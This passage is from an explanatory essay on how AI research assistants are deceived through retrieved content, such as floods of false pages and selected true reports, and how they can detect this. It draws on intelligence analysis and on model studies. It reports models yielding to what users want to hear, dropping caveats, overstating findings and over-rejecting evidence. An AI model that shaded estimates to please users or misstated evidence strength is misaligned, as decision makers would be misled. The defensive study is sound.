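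Audits disagree about how well this works. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of their answers. Maxim Alyukov, Mykola Makhortykh and colleagues tested four chatbots in *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?*, published later that year. They found that 5 percent of the answers repeated disinformation and 8 percent referred to websites linked to the Kremlin, usually with a warning that the claim was disputed.

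The two audits used different questions. NewsGuard's included leading questions and requests to write articles that treated the claims as true, so its figure is not an estimate of what ordinary users see. According to the second audit, which was small, chatbots referred to these websites mainly when reliable sources had published little on the subject, a situation known as a data void. If that is right, the lack of good pages matters more than the number of false ones. Companies have since replaced the models in both audits, so neither percentage describes current assistants.

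Flooding and selective truth leave different traces:

| Check | Flood of false pages | Selected true reports |
|---|---|---|
| Does the cited page support the sentence? | Yes | Yes |
| Do reliable sources contradict the claim? | Often, unless there is a data void | No |
| Does the publisher have a good record? | Usually not | Often |
| How many evidence roots are there? | Few or none | As many as the sender chooses to show |
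| Does the evidence represent the full record? | No | No |

Flooding an assistant with copies of false claims takes little effort and no real evidence. But someone may refute any of the claims, and the assistant can detect the copies by grouping them by origin. Deceiving with selected true reports takes more patience and works only if the adversary has some favorable facts to show.

The two methods can also support each other. Someone who wanted to promote the dressing could fill the web with absurd claims about it, then publish a careful website that refuted those claims and cited the six favorable tests. An assistant that compared the careful website with the absurd claims would be right to trust the website more, but would still end up with a ratio of 11 instead of 2.25.

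## Detecting deception without distrusting everything

Someone who learns how well true reports can mislead may start to doubt every report, which is also a mistake. *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception* (Heuer, 1981) cites ten cases in which one side in a war obtained detailed plans for an enemy attack. The victims believed all five fake sets of plans and rejected four of the five genuine ones, so they judged one case in ten correctly, when guessing at random would have averaged five.

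Ten cases prove little, but Heuer gives reasons to expect both errors. A deceiver usually sends reports that fit what the victim already believes. A victim who becomes more suspicious will most doubt the reports that don't fit, and those may well be the true ones. An analyst who doubts all the evidence also has to rely more on prior beliefs, which the deceiver is exploiting. And deception is a tempting explanation for anything puzzling, because an analyst can make almost any evidence fit it.

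Exposing a false report may not undo its effect. Heuer describes an experiment in which people tried to tell real suicide notes from fictitious ones and received scores unrelated to their answers. They went on believing they were good or bad at the task even after the researchers admitted the scores were fake. An AI research assistant has an advantage because it can remove a discredited document and rerun the whole analysis without it.

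### Adding deception to the matrix

Heuer recommended comparing several hypotheses as a defense against deception, and later developed ACH partly for that purpose. But Stech and Elsässer (2004) worry in *Midway Revisited* that ACH can make analysts easier to deceive. Analysts may ask how likely a hypothesis is given the evidence without asking how likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were false. A deceiver can then mislead them by faking a sign that often accompanies a plan but can also appear without it.

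In their example, krypton gas is detected in a Middle Eastern country. They treat krypton as a by-product of uranium enrichment, so an analyst might conclude that the country has a nuclear weapons program. (Radioactive krypton is actually a sign of reprocessing spent reactor fuel, but the logic is the same.) However, companies also use krypton to test pipelines for leaks, and a government without a weapons program might release the gas on purpose as a cheap way to frighten its neighbors.

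Stech and Elsässer give no figures, so these are invented. The probability of finding krypton is 0.9 if there is a program and 1 if the government is bluffing. If neither is true, it is 0.05 where pipelines are rare and 0.6 where they are common.

| Hypothesis | Before | After finding krypton, few pipelines | After finding krypton, many pipelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons program | 10% | 49% | 14% |
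| No program, gas released as a bluff | 5% | 27% | 8% |
| Neither | 85% | 23% | 78% |

Where pipelines are rare, an analyst who never considered a bluff and assigned its 5 percent to "neither" would estimate a 67 percent probability of a program.

The criticism is a little unfair to Heuer, whose method already compares each item with every hypothesis. A matrix with columns for leak testing and bluffing would have shown that krypton is weak evidence. The danger is that analysts leave those columns out, and the procedure that Stech and Elsässer propose makes this harder to do:

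1. List the hypotheses, including ones in which the adversary is hiding or faking something, and add "other" for whatever nobody has thought of.
2. For each item of evidence, estimate its probability if each hypothesis is true and if it is false.
3. Do the same for things that nobody has observed yet, and rank them by how well they would separate the hypotheses.
4. Send collectors to look for the ones at the top.

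The ranking shows what a deceiver would have to hide, what a deceiver might fake, and what would be useless to look for. Finding more krypton would hardly help to tell a program from a bluff, since its probability is 0.9 if there is a program and 1 if there is a bluff. But a real program needs a large guarded plant, and a bluffing government has little reason to build one. Suppose satellites have a 0.8 probability of finding such a plant if there is a program and 0.1 if there is only a bluff. Finding it has a likelihood ratio of 8 in favor of a program, and a thorough search that finds nothing has a ratio of 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22. McNaught (2011), in *Detecting Deception Within a Probabilistic Modelling Framework*, found that including such negative evidence improved computer models for detecting deception.

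Stech and Elsässer demonstrate their method on the Battle of Midway in 1942, when American aircraft carriers ambushed a Japanese fleet that had expected to surprise them. They start with a 9 percent probability of an ambush and calculate that the intelligence available to Japan should have raised it to 98 percent. But they chose the probabilities 62 years after the battle, knowing how it ended, so the example illustrates the method without testing it.

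They also made simpler tallies of 18 items of evidence. Ten items favored an ambush and seven opposed it under ordinary ACH, compared with nine and seven under their version, so the change made almost no difference. One of the items was a sighting of the American carriers on the morning of the battle, when it was too late to change the plan. They say the Japanese planners' main failure was never considering all the evidence and all the hypotheses together, which ordinary ACH would also have corrected.

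### One bad source or a coordinated deception

Stech and Elsässer distinguish local deception, a fault in one source, from global deception, which an adversary coordinates across many. A satellite photograph may show nothing because of fog or enemy smoke. A spy may invent a story to earn more money or because an enemy service controls them. Analysts often cannot tell which it is from a single report. But a coordinated deception has to point the same way across different times, events and kinds of source, which unrelated faults are unlikely to do.

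In *Some Lessons in Intelligence*, a 1993 talk at CIA headquarters, the physicist R. V. Jones drew on his work in British scientific intelligence during the Second World War. He advised watching an enemy through as many channels as possible, since the enemy may fail to block or fake some of them. He also advised examining each channel more closely, because a false signal may not match a real one in detail. Stech and Elsässer report two more of his ideas. Analysts can check whether the data vary as much as genuine data do, and can set up experiments that force an enemy to reveal more.

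At Midway, both sides had a chance to do this. In late May 1942, radio traffic suggested that the American carriers were in the South Pacific, but Japanese aircraft had not seen them there since the middle of the month. Stech and Elsässer suggest that a fake Japanese attack in the area might have exposed the radio deception. The Americans, who knew that Japan planned to attack a place it called "AF", ran an experiment by having Midway report by uncoded radio that it was short of water. When the Americans then intercepted Japanese messages reporting that AF was short of water, they knew the target was Midway.

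Analysts can also detect deception by patiently comparing evidence over time. Bruce (2020), in *The Rise and Fall of an Intelligence Discipline*, describes two underground Soviet command centers near Moscow that looked like research facilities in satellite images. In the early 1980s, U.S. Air Force analysts exposed them by comparing ten years of images for anomalies.

An AI research assistant checking the wound dressing might use a trial registry, a regulator's files, foreign journals and nurses' reports as its channels. It could also run a small experiment by asking the manufacturer for the results of a particular registered trial.

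The check on variation needs enough data. If the dressing prevents infections, four trials picked at random will all be favorable 41 percent of the time (0.8⁴), so four out of four is not suspicious. The manufacturer's six favorable pain tests out of six are more suspicious, because even a dressing that works would produce that result only 5 percent of the time (0.6⁶).

Journals that prefer favorable results would produce the same consistent pattern as an adversary, so the pattern does not prove deception. The assistant can report that the evidence looks selected without accusing anyone, and the purchasing manager needs the missing trials in either case.

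### When every denial is a cover story

Before the Iraq war, writers of the president's daily briefs made the opposite error. The WMD Commission found that they dismissed information that seemed to contradict the prevailing view, calling it a "cover story" or deliberate deception without justifying the claim.

A cover story is sometimes a good explanation, but it has a cost. Suppose an analyst thinks there is an 80 percent chance that a country has a secret weapons program, and one of its scientists says that the program ended years ago. If there is no program, the scientist would say this 95 percent of the time. If there is one, there is a 30 percent chance that officials have coached the scientist to deny it, and an uncoached scientist would deny it 10 percent of the time. The likelihood ratio of the denial is

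(0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.1) / 0.95 = 0.37/0.95, or about 0.39.

The probability that the program exists falls from 80 to 61 percent. An analyst who assumes that officials coached the scientist replaces 0.37 with 1, and the probability rises to 81 percent. That analyst mistakenly treats a 30 percent chance of coaching as a certainty because the scientist denied the program. To raise that 30 percent, the analyst needs other evidence, such as several scientists using the same phrases or travel records that contradict the story.

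One safeguard is to write down before the interview which answers would make it less likely that a program exists. If an admission and a denial would both make it more likely, the analyst has made a mistake.

The CIA had its own long episode of this kind while James Angleton ran its counterintelligence staff, from 1954 to 1974. For about a decade, some officers suspected that the defector Yuri Nosenko was part of a Soviet "master plot". Heuer uses the case to show that a deception hypothesis is almost impossible to disprove once an analyst assumes it. According to Bruce, the experience left senior officers so hostile to talk of deception that they resisted new work on it in the 1980s.

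False suspicions can also do harm in war and diplomacy. In 1977, Israeli military intelligence judged that the Egyptian president's plan to visit Jerusalem was probably a trick to hide preparations for an attack, but it was a real peace initiative. In December 1943, Britain asked the United States for equipment to defend against the V-1, a German flying bomb. Jones recalls that the American chiefs of staff suspected a German ruse to distract the Allies from preparing the Normandy landings. They agreed to help if an expert of their choosing could see all the evidence, and sent H. P. Robertson, a Princeton mathematician, who was convinced within an hour that the threat was real. An assistant can make such a review possible by saving every document it used, along with those it rejected as suspicious.

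### Why most alarms are false

Suppose someone has planted or selected documents to mislead an assistant in 2 percent of the document sets it retrieves. A detector catches 80 percent of these seeded sets and wrongly flags 10 percent of the rest. Of 1,000 sets, 20 are seeded, and the detector catches 16 of them. It also flags 98 of the 980 clean sets. Only 16 of the 114 sets it flags, or 14 percent, are seeded.

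The result depends heavily on how common seeding is, which nobody knows and which must differ between subjects.

| Share of sets that are seeded | Correct alarms per 1,000 sets | False alarms per 1,000 sets | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1.6 | 99.8 | 2% |
| 2% | 16 | 98 | 14% |
| 10% | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| 20% | 160 | 80 | 67% |

If 2 percent of sets are seeded, an assistant that discarded every flagged set would lose about six clean sets for each seeded one it removed. It should treat a flag as a reason to search further. A second check with the same error rates, applied to the 114 flagged sets, would flag about 13 of the 16 seeded sets and 10 of the 98 clean ones, so 57 percent of the sets flagged twice would be seeded. However, the two checks together would catch only 64 percent of all seeded sets. These figures also assume that the checks fail for unrelated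 reasons, and asking the same model again in different words may just repeat the error.

*MABPD* (Joshi, Dhyani and colleagues, 2026) describes a media bias detector that shows the same problem. Three copies of Llama 3.3 70B look for biased language, weak evidence and slanted framing, and debate the unclear cases. In a test on 4,121 sentences labeled by experts, the detector caught 85 percent of the biased sentences and wrongly flagged 16 percent of the neutral ones. Of the sentences it flagged, 87 percent were biased, but only because more than half of the test sentences were. If 2 percent of the test sentences had been biased, only about 10 percent of the flagged ones would have been.

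The detector's misses are more relevant to source selection. Joshi and colleagues examined 100 of them and attributed 46 to omission, 32 to the choice of sources and 22 to subtle framing. These figures do not show how often the detector catches omissions, because the researchers did not sort the cases it caught in the same way.

In the debate, an accusation of bias has no weight unless the model can quote the text to support it. This rule prevents unfounded accusations, but it probably makes omissions hard to catch, because nobody can quote a missing sentence. A research assistant could keep the rule and also accept another kind of proof, such as a registry entry for a trial that the article should have mentioned.

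### Tests on language models

*Worse than Zero-shot?* (Zeng, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on RAGuard, a set of 2,648 claims by American presidential candidates, which the fact-checking organization PolitiFact had already judged. The researchers collected Reddit posts about the claims. Many of the posts mixed facts with opinion or left out important context. All eight models judged the claims less accurately after a search of these posts than with no posts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 75 percent to 70 percent with one post and 69 percent with five.

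When the models were given only posts labeled as misleading, all of them scored below 50 percent, which is worse than guessing, even though their instructions included a warning that the posts might be wrong. But Zeng and colleagues had labeled a post as misleading if it led GPT-4 to the wrong verdict, so the way they chose the posts partly explains the low scores. The results of the ordinary search do not have this flaw, although the models may have memorized some of PolitiFact's verdicts in training, which would inflate their accuracy without posts.

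In a small comparison, two people with little knowledge of politics judged claims more accurately when they had the posts, and two experts did about equally well with or without them. A model that ignored every post would have avoided the harm but lost whatever helped the two non-experts.

*Attacks by Content* (Schlichtkrull, 2025) tested whether fact-checking protects models. In 60 invented scenarios, a search returned a deceptive document, such as an appeal from a fake charity, and 19 models decided whether to include it in a summary for the user. Some versions of the scenarios added a sentence refuting the document, a warning about its source, or both.

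| Added information | Deceptive documents passed on, average of 19 models |
|---|---|
| None | 89% |
| Refutation | 39% |
| Warning about the source | 15% |
| Both | 5% |

These effects are large, but the models were given the refutations and warnings. A real assistant would have to find or write them, and Schlichtkrull notes that the best fact-checking systems of 2024 judged only 60 to 65 percent of real claims correctly. The results also cover only deceptive documents, so a model that rejected everything would have a perfect score. Warnings about the source worked better than refutations, which may mean that the models were reacting to a bad reputation and would also reject an honest document that carried such a warning. Refutations also don't help against the manufacturer's favorable trials, because those trials are true.

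Some models reject too much. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Selective Evidence Adoption* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested two small models on search results that mixed useful evidence with unsafe material. Qwen3.5-4B rejected everything in 55 percent of cases, accepted everything in 15 percent, and picked out the useful part in 30 percent. The larger Qwen3.5-9B rejected everything in 70 percent and picked out the useful part in only 20 percent. When the results contained outdated information or bad formatting instead of unsafe material, both models picked out the useful part every time.

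Chen and colleagues then trained the 4B model to be more selective. On a separate test, the share of answers that were complete, correct and free of the planted material rose from 22 to 26 percent, but the gain was not statistically significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons. Before training, 85 percent of the answers were complete and correct, but most of those also repeated something planted. A planted phrase counted against an answer even if the model mentioned it only in its reasoning.

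### Suspicion that evidence can remove

Bruce includes "true but tailored information" in his definition of deception, but none of these experiments tests it alone, because the material in each also contained falsehoods, opinions or hidden instructions. The experiment by Xiao and colleagues with reordered medical studies came closer, but it did not test whether the models noticed that their evidence was one-sided.

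A better test would keep the documents the same and change only the selection rule. A model could receive the four favorable infection trials of the wound dressing three times, each time with a different rule from the earlier calculation. The right answer is 99.6 percent if someone picked the trials at random, 89 percent if the manufacturer shows four favorable trials whenever it has them, and 6 percent if it publishes every favorable trial and no others.

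Both a gullible model that is confident all three times and a cynical one that is doubtful all three times would fail the test. The test would also show whether a model can calculate how much to doubt, which the experiments with deceptive documents do not show.

An assistant rarely knows how the documents were selected, so it has to treat selection as a hypothesis, as Stech and Elsässer recommend. Suppose it sees a 10 percent chance that the trials come from a manufacturer that shows four favorable trials whenever it has four, and a 90 percent chance that they are a random sample.

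| Hypothesis | Before | Probability of seeing four favorable trials | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works, random sample | 45% | 0.41 | 76% |
| Works, manufacturer's choice | 5% | 0.999 | 21% |
| Useless, random sample | 45% | 0.0016 | 0.3% |
| Useless, manufacturer's choice | 5% | 0.12 | 2.5% |

The probability that the dressing works is now 97 percent, compared with 99.6 percent without any suspicion. The assistant can therefore be modestly suspicious without throwing away good evidence. Nearly 90 percent of the remaining doubt is in the last row, so the assistant should look for unpublished trials instead of rereading the four it has.

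If the registry lists ten trials, the assistant should look for the other six and report any it cannot find. If the registry lists only four, the manufacturer had no others to leave out, and the probability returns to 99.6 percent. The assistant should commit to this rule before it searches. Otherwise it could always suppose, without evidence, that the manufacturer had kept more trials out of the registry.

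## Keeping caveats intact on the way to the decision maker

In 1993 a CIA report on Russian air defenses reached the Pentagon with a clear warning that the agency distrusted the report's source. Pentagon sources later told Time magazine that Air Force officials had removed the warning from the summary they sent to John Deutch, then a senior defense official. The officials valued the report because it strengthened the case for the F-22, a $73 billion fighter program.

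A caveat is a warning attached to a report about its source, reliability or limits. This one mattered because the information came from double agents under Moscow's control. Suppose the source reports a powerful new missile. A reader who trusts the source to be right 90 percent of the time would raise a probability of 50 percent to 90 percent. A reader who has seen the warning, and sees an even chance that Moscow controls the source and would have it report a missile either way, would raise it only to 63 percent. (The arithmetic is the same as for the dock worker whose officer paid only for news of weapons.)

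One officer inside the CIA also left out caveats, sending senior officials 16 reports without mentioning that they came from double agents. An AI research assistant shortens almost every source it uses, so it can drop caveats even without a motive.

### Directives 203 and 206

American intelligence agencies now have rules against such losses. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, issued two directives in 2007 and replaced both in January 2015. Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), sets nine standards for analysis. Three of them require analysts to include caveats by describing the quality of their sources, explaining the uncertainty in their main judgements, and separating evidence from assumptions and judgements. Later amendments added yearly training and strengthened the office that hears analysts' complaints.

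ODNI's Directive 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, requires a descriptor for each cited source. The descriptor briefly explains whatever affects the source's quality, such as its access, its motives, the age of its information or the possibility of deception. For intelligence and diplomatic reports, analysts must take the descriptor from the original document, and they must note and explain any substantial change.

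An analyst who followed this rule could not silently drop a warning about a double agent. But the rule covers reports that intelligence agencies write, so it probably would not have applied to a summary by officials promoting an aircraft.

Directive 206 also encourages analysts to add a statement about their sources as a whole, including which ones matter most and which agree or conflict. This statement is the natural place to say that the sources may be unrepresentative, because the citations don't show what the analysts left out. The directive forbids adding background references solely to show how widely the analysts searched, which keeps reports short but also hides the documents they read and didn't use.

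The Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Community Directives* lists a December 2024 supplement to Directive 206, on citing public and commercial information. According to Pangea Research, the supplement also covers how analysts should document their use of an AI tool.

### Probability and confidence

Samet's Army captains thought "possibly true" could mean anything from 40 to 80 percent. Directive 203 reduces this kind of confusion by giving each term a range:

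| Probability | Term | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | Almost no chance | Remote |
| 5–20% | Very unlikely | Highly improbable |
| 20–45% | Unlikely | Improbable |
| 45–55% | Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | Likely | Probable |
| 80–95% | Very likely | Highly probable |
| 95–99% | Almost certain | Nearly certain |

A probability is an estimate of how likely an event is, and confidence describes how good the evidence and reasoning behind the estimate are. Suppose a hospital has treated 10,000 burns with an old dressing, and 3,000 of them became infected. It has tried a new dressing on ten burns, and three became infected. The simplest estimate of the risk to the next patient is 30 percent with either dressing, so an infection is "unlikely" with both. But the hospital should have high confidence in the estimate for the old dressing and low confidence in the estimate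 for the new one.

The difference shows up when more evidence arrives. If seven of the next ten burns under each dressing became infected, the estimate would stay at 30 percent for the old dressing (3,007 of 10,010) but rise to 50 percent for the new one (10 of 20), a "roughly even chance".

Directive 203 forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence. "We have low confidence that an infection is unlikely" might mean that weak evidence points to a low risk, or that the risk is probably high. Two sentences are clearer: "An infection is unlikely with the new dressing. Our confidence is low because only ten patients have used it."

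Terms like "likely" also need care when one claim depends on another. Suppose a trial is likely to be sound, and a sound trial is likely to apply to this hospital's patients. If "likely" means 55 to 80 percent, the probability that the trial is both sound and applicable is between 30 percent (0.55²) and 64 percent (0.8²). An assistant that calls the combined claim "likely" will often overstate it.

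### Evidence, assumption and judgement

In Directive 203, an assumption is something the analyst supposes in order to frame or support an argument, and a judgement is a conclusion drawn from evidence, analysis and assumptions. The assistant's answer about the wound dressing and infections contains all three:

| Part of the answer | Statement |
|---|---|
| Evidence | Four published trials report fewer infections |
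| Assumption | These four are typical of all the trials |
| Judgement | The dressing almost certainly prevents infections |

Analysts must state an assumption if their argument depends on it or if it bridges an important gap, and explain what follows if it is wrong. The answer here depends on the assumption. If ten trials took place and the manufacturer published all the favorable ones and no others, the probability that the dressing works is 6 percent instead of 99.6 percent. The assistant's original answer gave the evidence and the judgement but left out the assumption.

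It is hard to tell whether the directives have improved analysis. Agencies must review their reports against the standards and send ODNI a status report every year. These reviews can show whether analysts follow the rules, but a report can describe its sources properly and still reach the wrong conclusion. The fixed terms make a better test possible, since 55 to 80 percent of the events that analysts call "likely" should happen. The test would also need to compare the results with judgements made without the rules. The public case for the directives rests mainly on reasoning about past failures rather than on such a test.

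### How language models handle caveats

The University of New Hampshire's *NSIA Scholarship in Action* (2026) describes a study in which John Borek and Seth Marcotte rated Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot on ODNI's scale and compared them with human analysts. The models did best at considering alternatives, explaining why the information mattered and arguing clearly. They struggled to describe the quality of sources, express uncertainty and separate facts from assumptions and judgements. A decision maker who judges a report by the clarity of its argument could therefore trust these models too much.

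Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organization, found a related weakness in language models (Abdurahaman, Puri and colleagues, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Abilities to Process and Understand Technical Policy Reports*, 2026). They gave models claims about research reports and asked how faithful each claim was to its source. The models chose from six categories, which distinguished problems such as partial errors, unsupported assertions and conflicting opinions. They chose correctly 48 to 54 percent of the time, compared with about 17 percent for random guessing, so they could often tell the categories apart, but not reliably. The researchers tested basic setups and suggest that newer reasoning models might do better.

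Du, Lu and Qu (2026) measured lost caveats more directly in *Possible or Definite?*, a study of medical text. They collected 1,200 medical documents and used software to mark 9,184 phrases that show how sure the writer was, such as "possible pneumonia". They then asked GPT-OSS-120B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 to summarize each document for another clinician or rewrite it for patients. Half the time, they also told the models to preserve uncertain statements. The table gives the range across the three models, counting only conditions that the new text still mentioned.

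| Task | Kept the original level of certainty | Became a definite statement |
|---|---|---|
| Summary for a clinician | 43–46% | 38–42% |
| The same, with the instruction | 56–63% | 24–29% |
| Version for patients | 34–39% | 43–45% |
| The same, with the instruction | 43–48% | 34–40% |

These figures are rough because about a third of the marked phrases were firm denials, such as "no evidence of", and the software marked phrases correctly only 82 percent of the time in a check of 90 documents. But when the models changed how certain a statement was, they usually made it more certain. They made a statement less certain than the original in only 1 to 2 percent of cases.

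The models may be dropping caveats that they can identify. When Du and colleagues showed Gemini one phrase at a time and asked how much certainty it expressed, the model chose the right level 78 percent of the time. The versions for patients lost the most caveats, although patients are the least able to check the original.

Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) looked for the same fault in research reports with citations in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*. They used language models to extract each report's main conclusions. One agent then searched the cited documents for support, and another searched for limits and contrary evidence. A final model scored each conclusion from 1 (a fair reflection of the evidence) to 5. The researchers treat a score of 3 or more as a material overstatement and 4 or more as severe.

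In one example, an assistant concluded that one method of generating images looked more promising than another. A paper it cited reported that people preferred the first method's images, but a table in the same paper showed that the first method scored lower on an automatic test.

These are the results for the largest of four sets of questions:

| System | Overstated conclusions | Severely overstated |
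|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27% | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52% | 4% |
| QUEST | 55% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60% | 6% |
| DR Tulu | 61% | 7% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93% | 35% |

Singha Roy and colleagues partly attribute overstatement to assistants citing pages without opening them. Luna opened only 19 percent of the pages it cited, but it was one of the two systems that overstated least, so this habit cannot explain the differences between systems. The scores also do not cover documents that an assistant never cited.

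The wording of scientific papers may contribute to the problem. "The dressing prevents infections" could mean that it always does, that it usually does, or that it did in one trial. *Generics in science communication* (2026) suggests that two leading language models interpret such statements more broadly than their authors may intend, and so write summaries that are too general.

More caveats can be lost when one model passes its work to another. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case in which the first model's confident answer may leave out uncertainty about which founder a question refers to and how two dates compare. The model that checks the answer does not receive that information. If each handoff preserves 60 percent of the caveats, and the losses are independent, about 22 percent survive three handoffs (0.6³).

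*Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) calls this kind of error a weak hallucination, because the model misrepresents the strength of the evidence without stating a false fact.

### When the reader wants a particular answer

The Air Force officials removed a caveat because it weakened their case. A language model may do something similar when users reveal which answer they want. Allen and Peterson (2026) tested this in *Intelligence Without Integrity* on 14 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4.

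The models analyzed invented data on prices at 50 hospitals, some of which had merged. Allen and Peterson built the data so that prices at the merged hospitals rose gradually in three of six departments. The average increase was about 4.2 percent by the end, but a sound analysis of the whole period would give roughly 2 percent. Each time, a model received the data with one of three requests: to determine whether hospitals raise prices after a merger, to show that they do, or to show that they don't. Most models answered each request 30 times.

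The models that were most accurate with the neutral request were often the easiest to steer. When asked to show that prices had not risen, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 all gave much smaller estimates than they did with the neutral request. The results were similar when the researchers relabeled the hospitals as shops and the prices as revenue.

A request to "show" something could be taken as a request for one-sided argument, though Allen and Peterson reply that a model can present its findings sympathetically without changing its estimate. A more serious problem is that they measured steering as a proportion of the neutral estimate. A one-point drop counts as 50 percent if the neutral estimate was 2 percent, but only 10 percent if it was 10 percent. This makes a model with a sensible low estimate look easier to steer than one whose estimate is far too high. A separate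 score for methods and results showed the same pattern, but the best models also had the most room to drop on that score. The experiment shows that accuracy did not protect models from steering, but it gives weaker evidence that accurate models are easier to steer.

Human analysts face a version of this pressure called politicization. Directive 203 forbids them to let a preference for a policy influence their judgements, but a rule cannot remove the pressure. Outside the Beltway's *Politicizing Intelligence* (2026) quotes a report in The Atlantic on an annual survey by the CIA's ombudsman for analytic integrity. According to that report, since Donald Trump returned to office, more employees have said that political influence is undermining objectivity. The survey is voluntary, and because its results are not public, the report relies on people familiar with them. The survey also measures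 what employees fear, not how many intelligence reports are distorted.

Analysts and models probably yield to pressure for different reasons. Curlee (2026) argues in *What They Want to Hear* that firings and lost security clearances are teaching intelligence officers to stay silent. A model may instead have learned to favor answers people like because those answers received higher ratings in training.

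The effects can differ too. In The Jerusalem Post's *US spy agencies to be investigated over Donald Trump handling, Democrats say*, Representative Jim Himes, a Democrat, says analysts hesitate to write about controversial topics. If an analyst writes nothing, the decision maker may not notice the gap. A steered model still produces a report, but with a different conclusion.

A model's bias is easier to test for, because a user can start again with a copy that has not seen the earlier request. Allen and Peterson recommend asking the same question in neutral, supportive and opposing terms. The purchasing manager could give an assistant the same documents each time and ask it to find out whether the dressing works, to show that it does, and to show that it doesn't. If the estimates differ, the wording has influenced the answer. The documents may still be a biased selection even if the estimates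 agree. An assistant could also avoid some of this influence by rewriting the question in neutral terms before it searches.

### Why a checker must see the sources

Deutch could have noticed the missing warning only by comparing the summary with the CIA's report. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) found that the same is true of a language model that checks another model's work.

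In one example, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. An assistant found three passages and replied that they did not give enough information. A judge model reviewed this answer three times without the passages and found nothing wrong. When it was also given the passages, it identified a price of $100 to $300 per square foot in one of them.

Kumar and colleagues then compared three judges on a large set of claims that people had labeled as supported or unsupported. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of unsupported claims a judge flags and the share of supported claims it accepts. Guessing gives 0.5. The judges scored 0.57 to 0.59 without the source documents and 0.78 to 0.80 with them. Every judge with the sources beat every judge without them, even though the most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest. As with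 alarms about deception, most of a judge's flags will be false if only one claim in ten is unsupported.

A trusted summary is a poor substitute for the source. When judges checked summaries of news articles for errors, those that saw a correct reference summary instead of the article did no better than those that saw neither. Seeing the article improved the judges' precision, but adding the reference summary removed most of that improvement, perhaps because judges mistook harmless differences between two good summaries for errors.

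However, judges given only the most relevant 11 percent of the source text found 98 percent as many errors as they did with the full text. Using such excerpts would reduce the reading needed to check claims, but caveats could be lost. A paper's warning about its small sample may appear pages away from the result and share few words with it, so a program that selects the passages closest to a claim could miss it. An assistant should add the sections on methods and limitations to whatever the program selects.

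The judge also needs the right questions. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) offers six about certainty, including whether a summary drops words such as "may" or "suggests", presents a preliminary finding as established fact, or turns one study's claim into a consensus. Kumar and colleagues found that judges raised fewer false alarms when they had to cite a numbered sentence from the source for each complaint.

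Bad feedback can make a model's answers worse than no feedback would. In one test, a model's first answers met 84 percent of the listed requirements, but only 70 percent after it revised them on the advice of a judge that had not seen the task. When the model was told only to revise, its answers met 87 percent, and when it received an accurate list of failures, they met 90 percent. Most real judges see at least the user's request, but a judge that saw the request without the requirements did nearly as much harm.

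### Where to put the warning

*AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024), an Alan Turing Institute study from well before the current models, examined how British analysts should explain the limits of AI to senior officials. The researchers held interviews and focus groups and ran an exercise with senior officials. The officials generally trusted AI more to identify events than to explain their causes, and were more willing to rely on its findings when other sources confirmed them.

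Hughes and colleagues recommended standard terms for AI's limitations, optional expert briefings just before important decisions, and a layered report that gives everyone a plain assessment and provides technical details on request. Providing details only on request suits error rates and other information that few ministers would read. It would be dangerous for a caveat that could change the decision, because an official who doesn't know about a problem has no reason to ask about it.

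An assistant can preserve such caveats by storing them separately from its prose. When it reads a source, it can copy each important caveat word for word and link it to the claims it affects. Software can then check that every claim in the final answer still has its caveats, and require a reason for any that the model removed or reworded, much as Directive 206 does for source descriptors. If one model passes its work to another, the next model would also receive the original caveats along with the summary.

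Some systems attach a confidence level to each claim instead. The research agent in *Towards Trustworthy Report Generation* (2026) gives higher confidence to claims backed by figures or scientific facts than to claims about policy or philosophy. That is often sensible, but a precise figure can come from one bad trial. Like ODNI's fixed terms, the levels need to be tested against real outcomes. Readers also can't tell from a level alone what is wrong with the evidence.

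None of this prevents a person from copying the conclusion into an email and leaving out the rest. Directive 203's rule about separate sentences helps clarity but makes this easier, because someone can delete the sentence about confidence and the rest will still read as complete. An assistant can make the caveat harder to lose by putting the claim and its main weakness in the same statement, such as "In the only ten patients treated so far, three burns became infected."

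## Combining the checks in one research assistant

An assistant can keep every caveat and still mislead if it counts copies as separate evidence or overlooks unfavorable studies. Each check catches errors that the others miss, so their effects are easiest to see together in a single case.

### A minister asks about bees

In an invented example, an agriculture minister asks an AI research assistant whether a pesticide harms bees. The assistant retrieves 40 documents, of which 33 report no harm and seven report harm. In an ordinary summary, the assistant would tell the minister that most of the evidence suggests the pesticide is safe for bees.

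When the assistant traces each document to its evidence root, the original study behind it, only nine studies remain:

| Studies | Who paid | What they measured | Result | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | The maker | Deaths of adult honeybees over four days | No harm | 30 |
| 1 | A university | Size of honeybee colonies over a summer | No harm | 3 |
| 2 | A public research fund | New bumblebee queens near treated fields | Harm | 7 |

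Suppose a study gives the right answer 80 percent of the time, so each result has a likelihood ratio of 4, and the odds start even. Counting documents would give odds of 4²⁶ to 1, or more than a quadrillion to 1, that the pesticide is harmless. Counting studies reduces the odds to 4⁵, or 1,024 to 1, which is less extreme but still leads to the conclusion that the pesticide is harmless.

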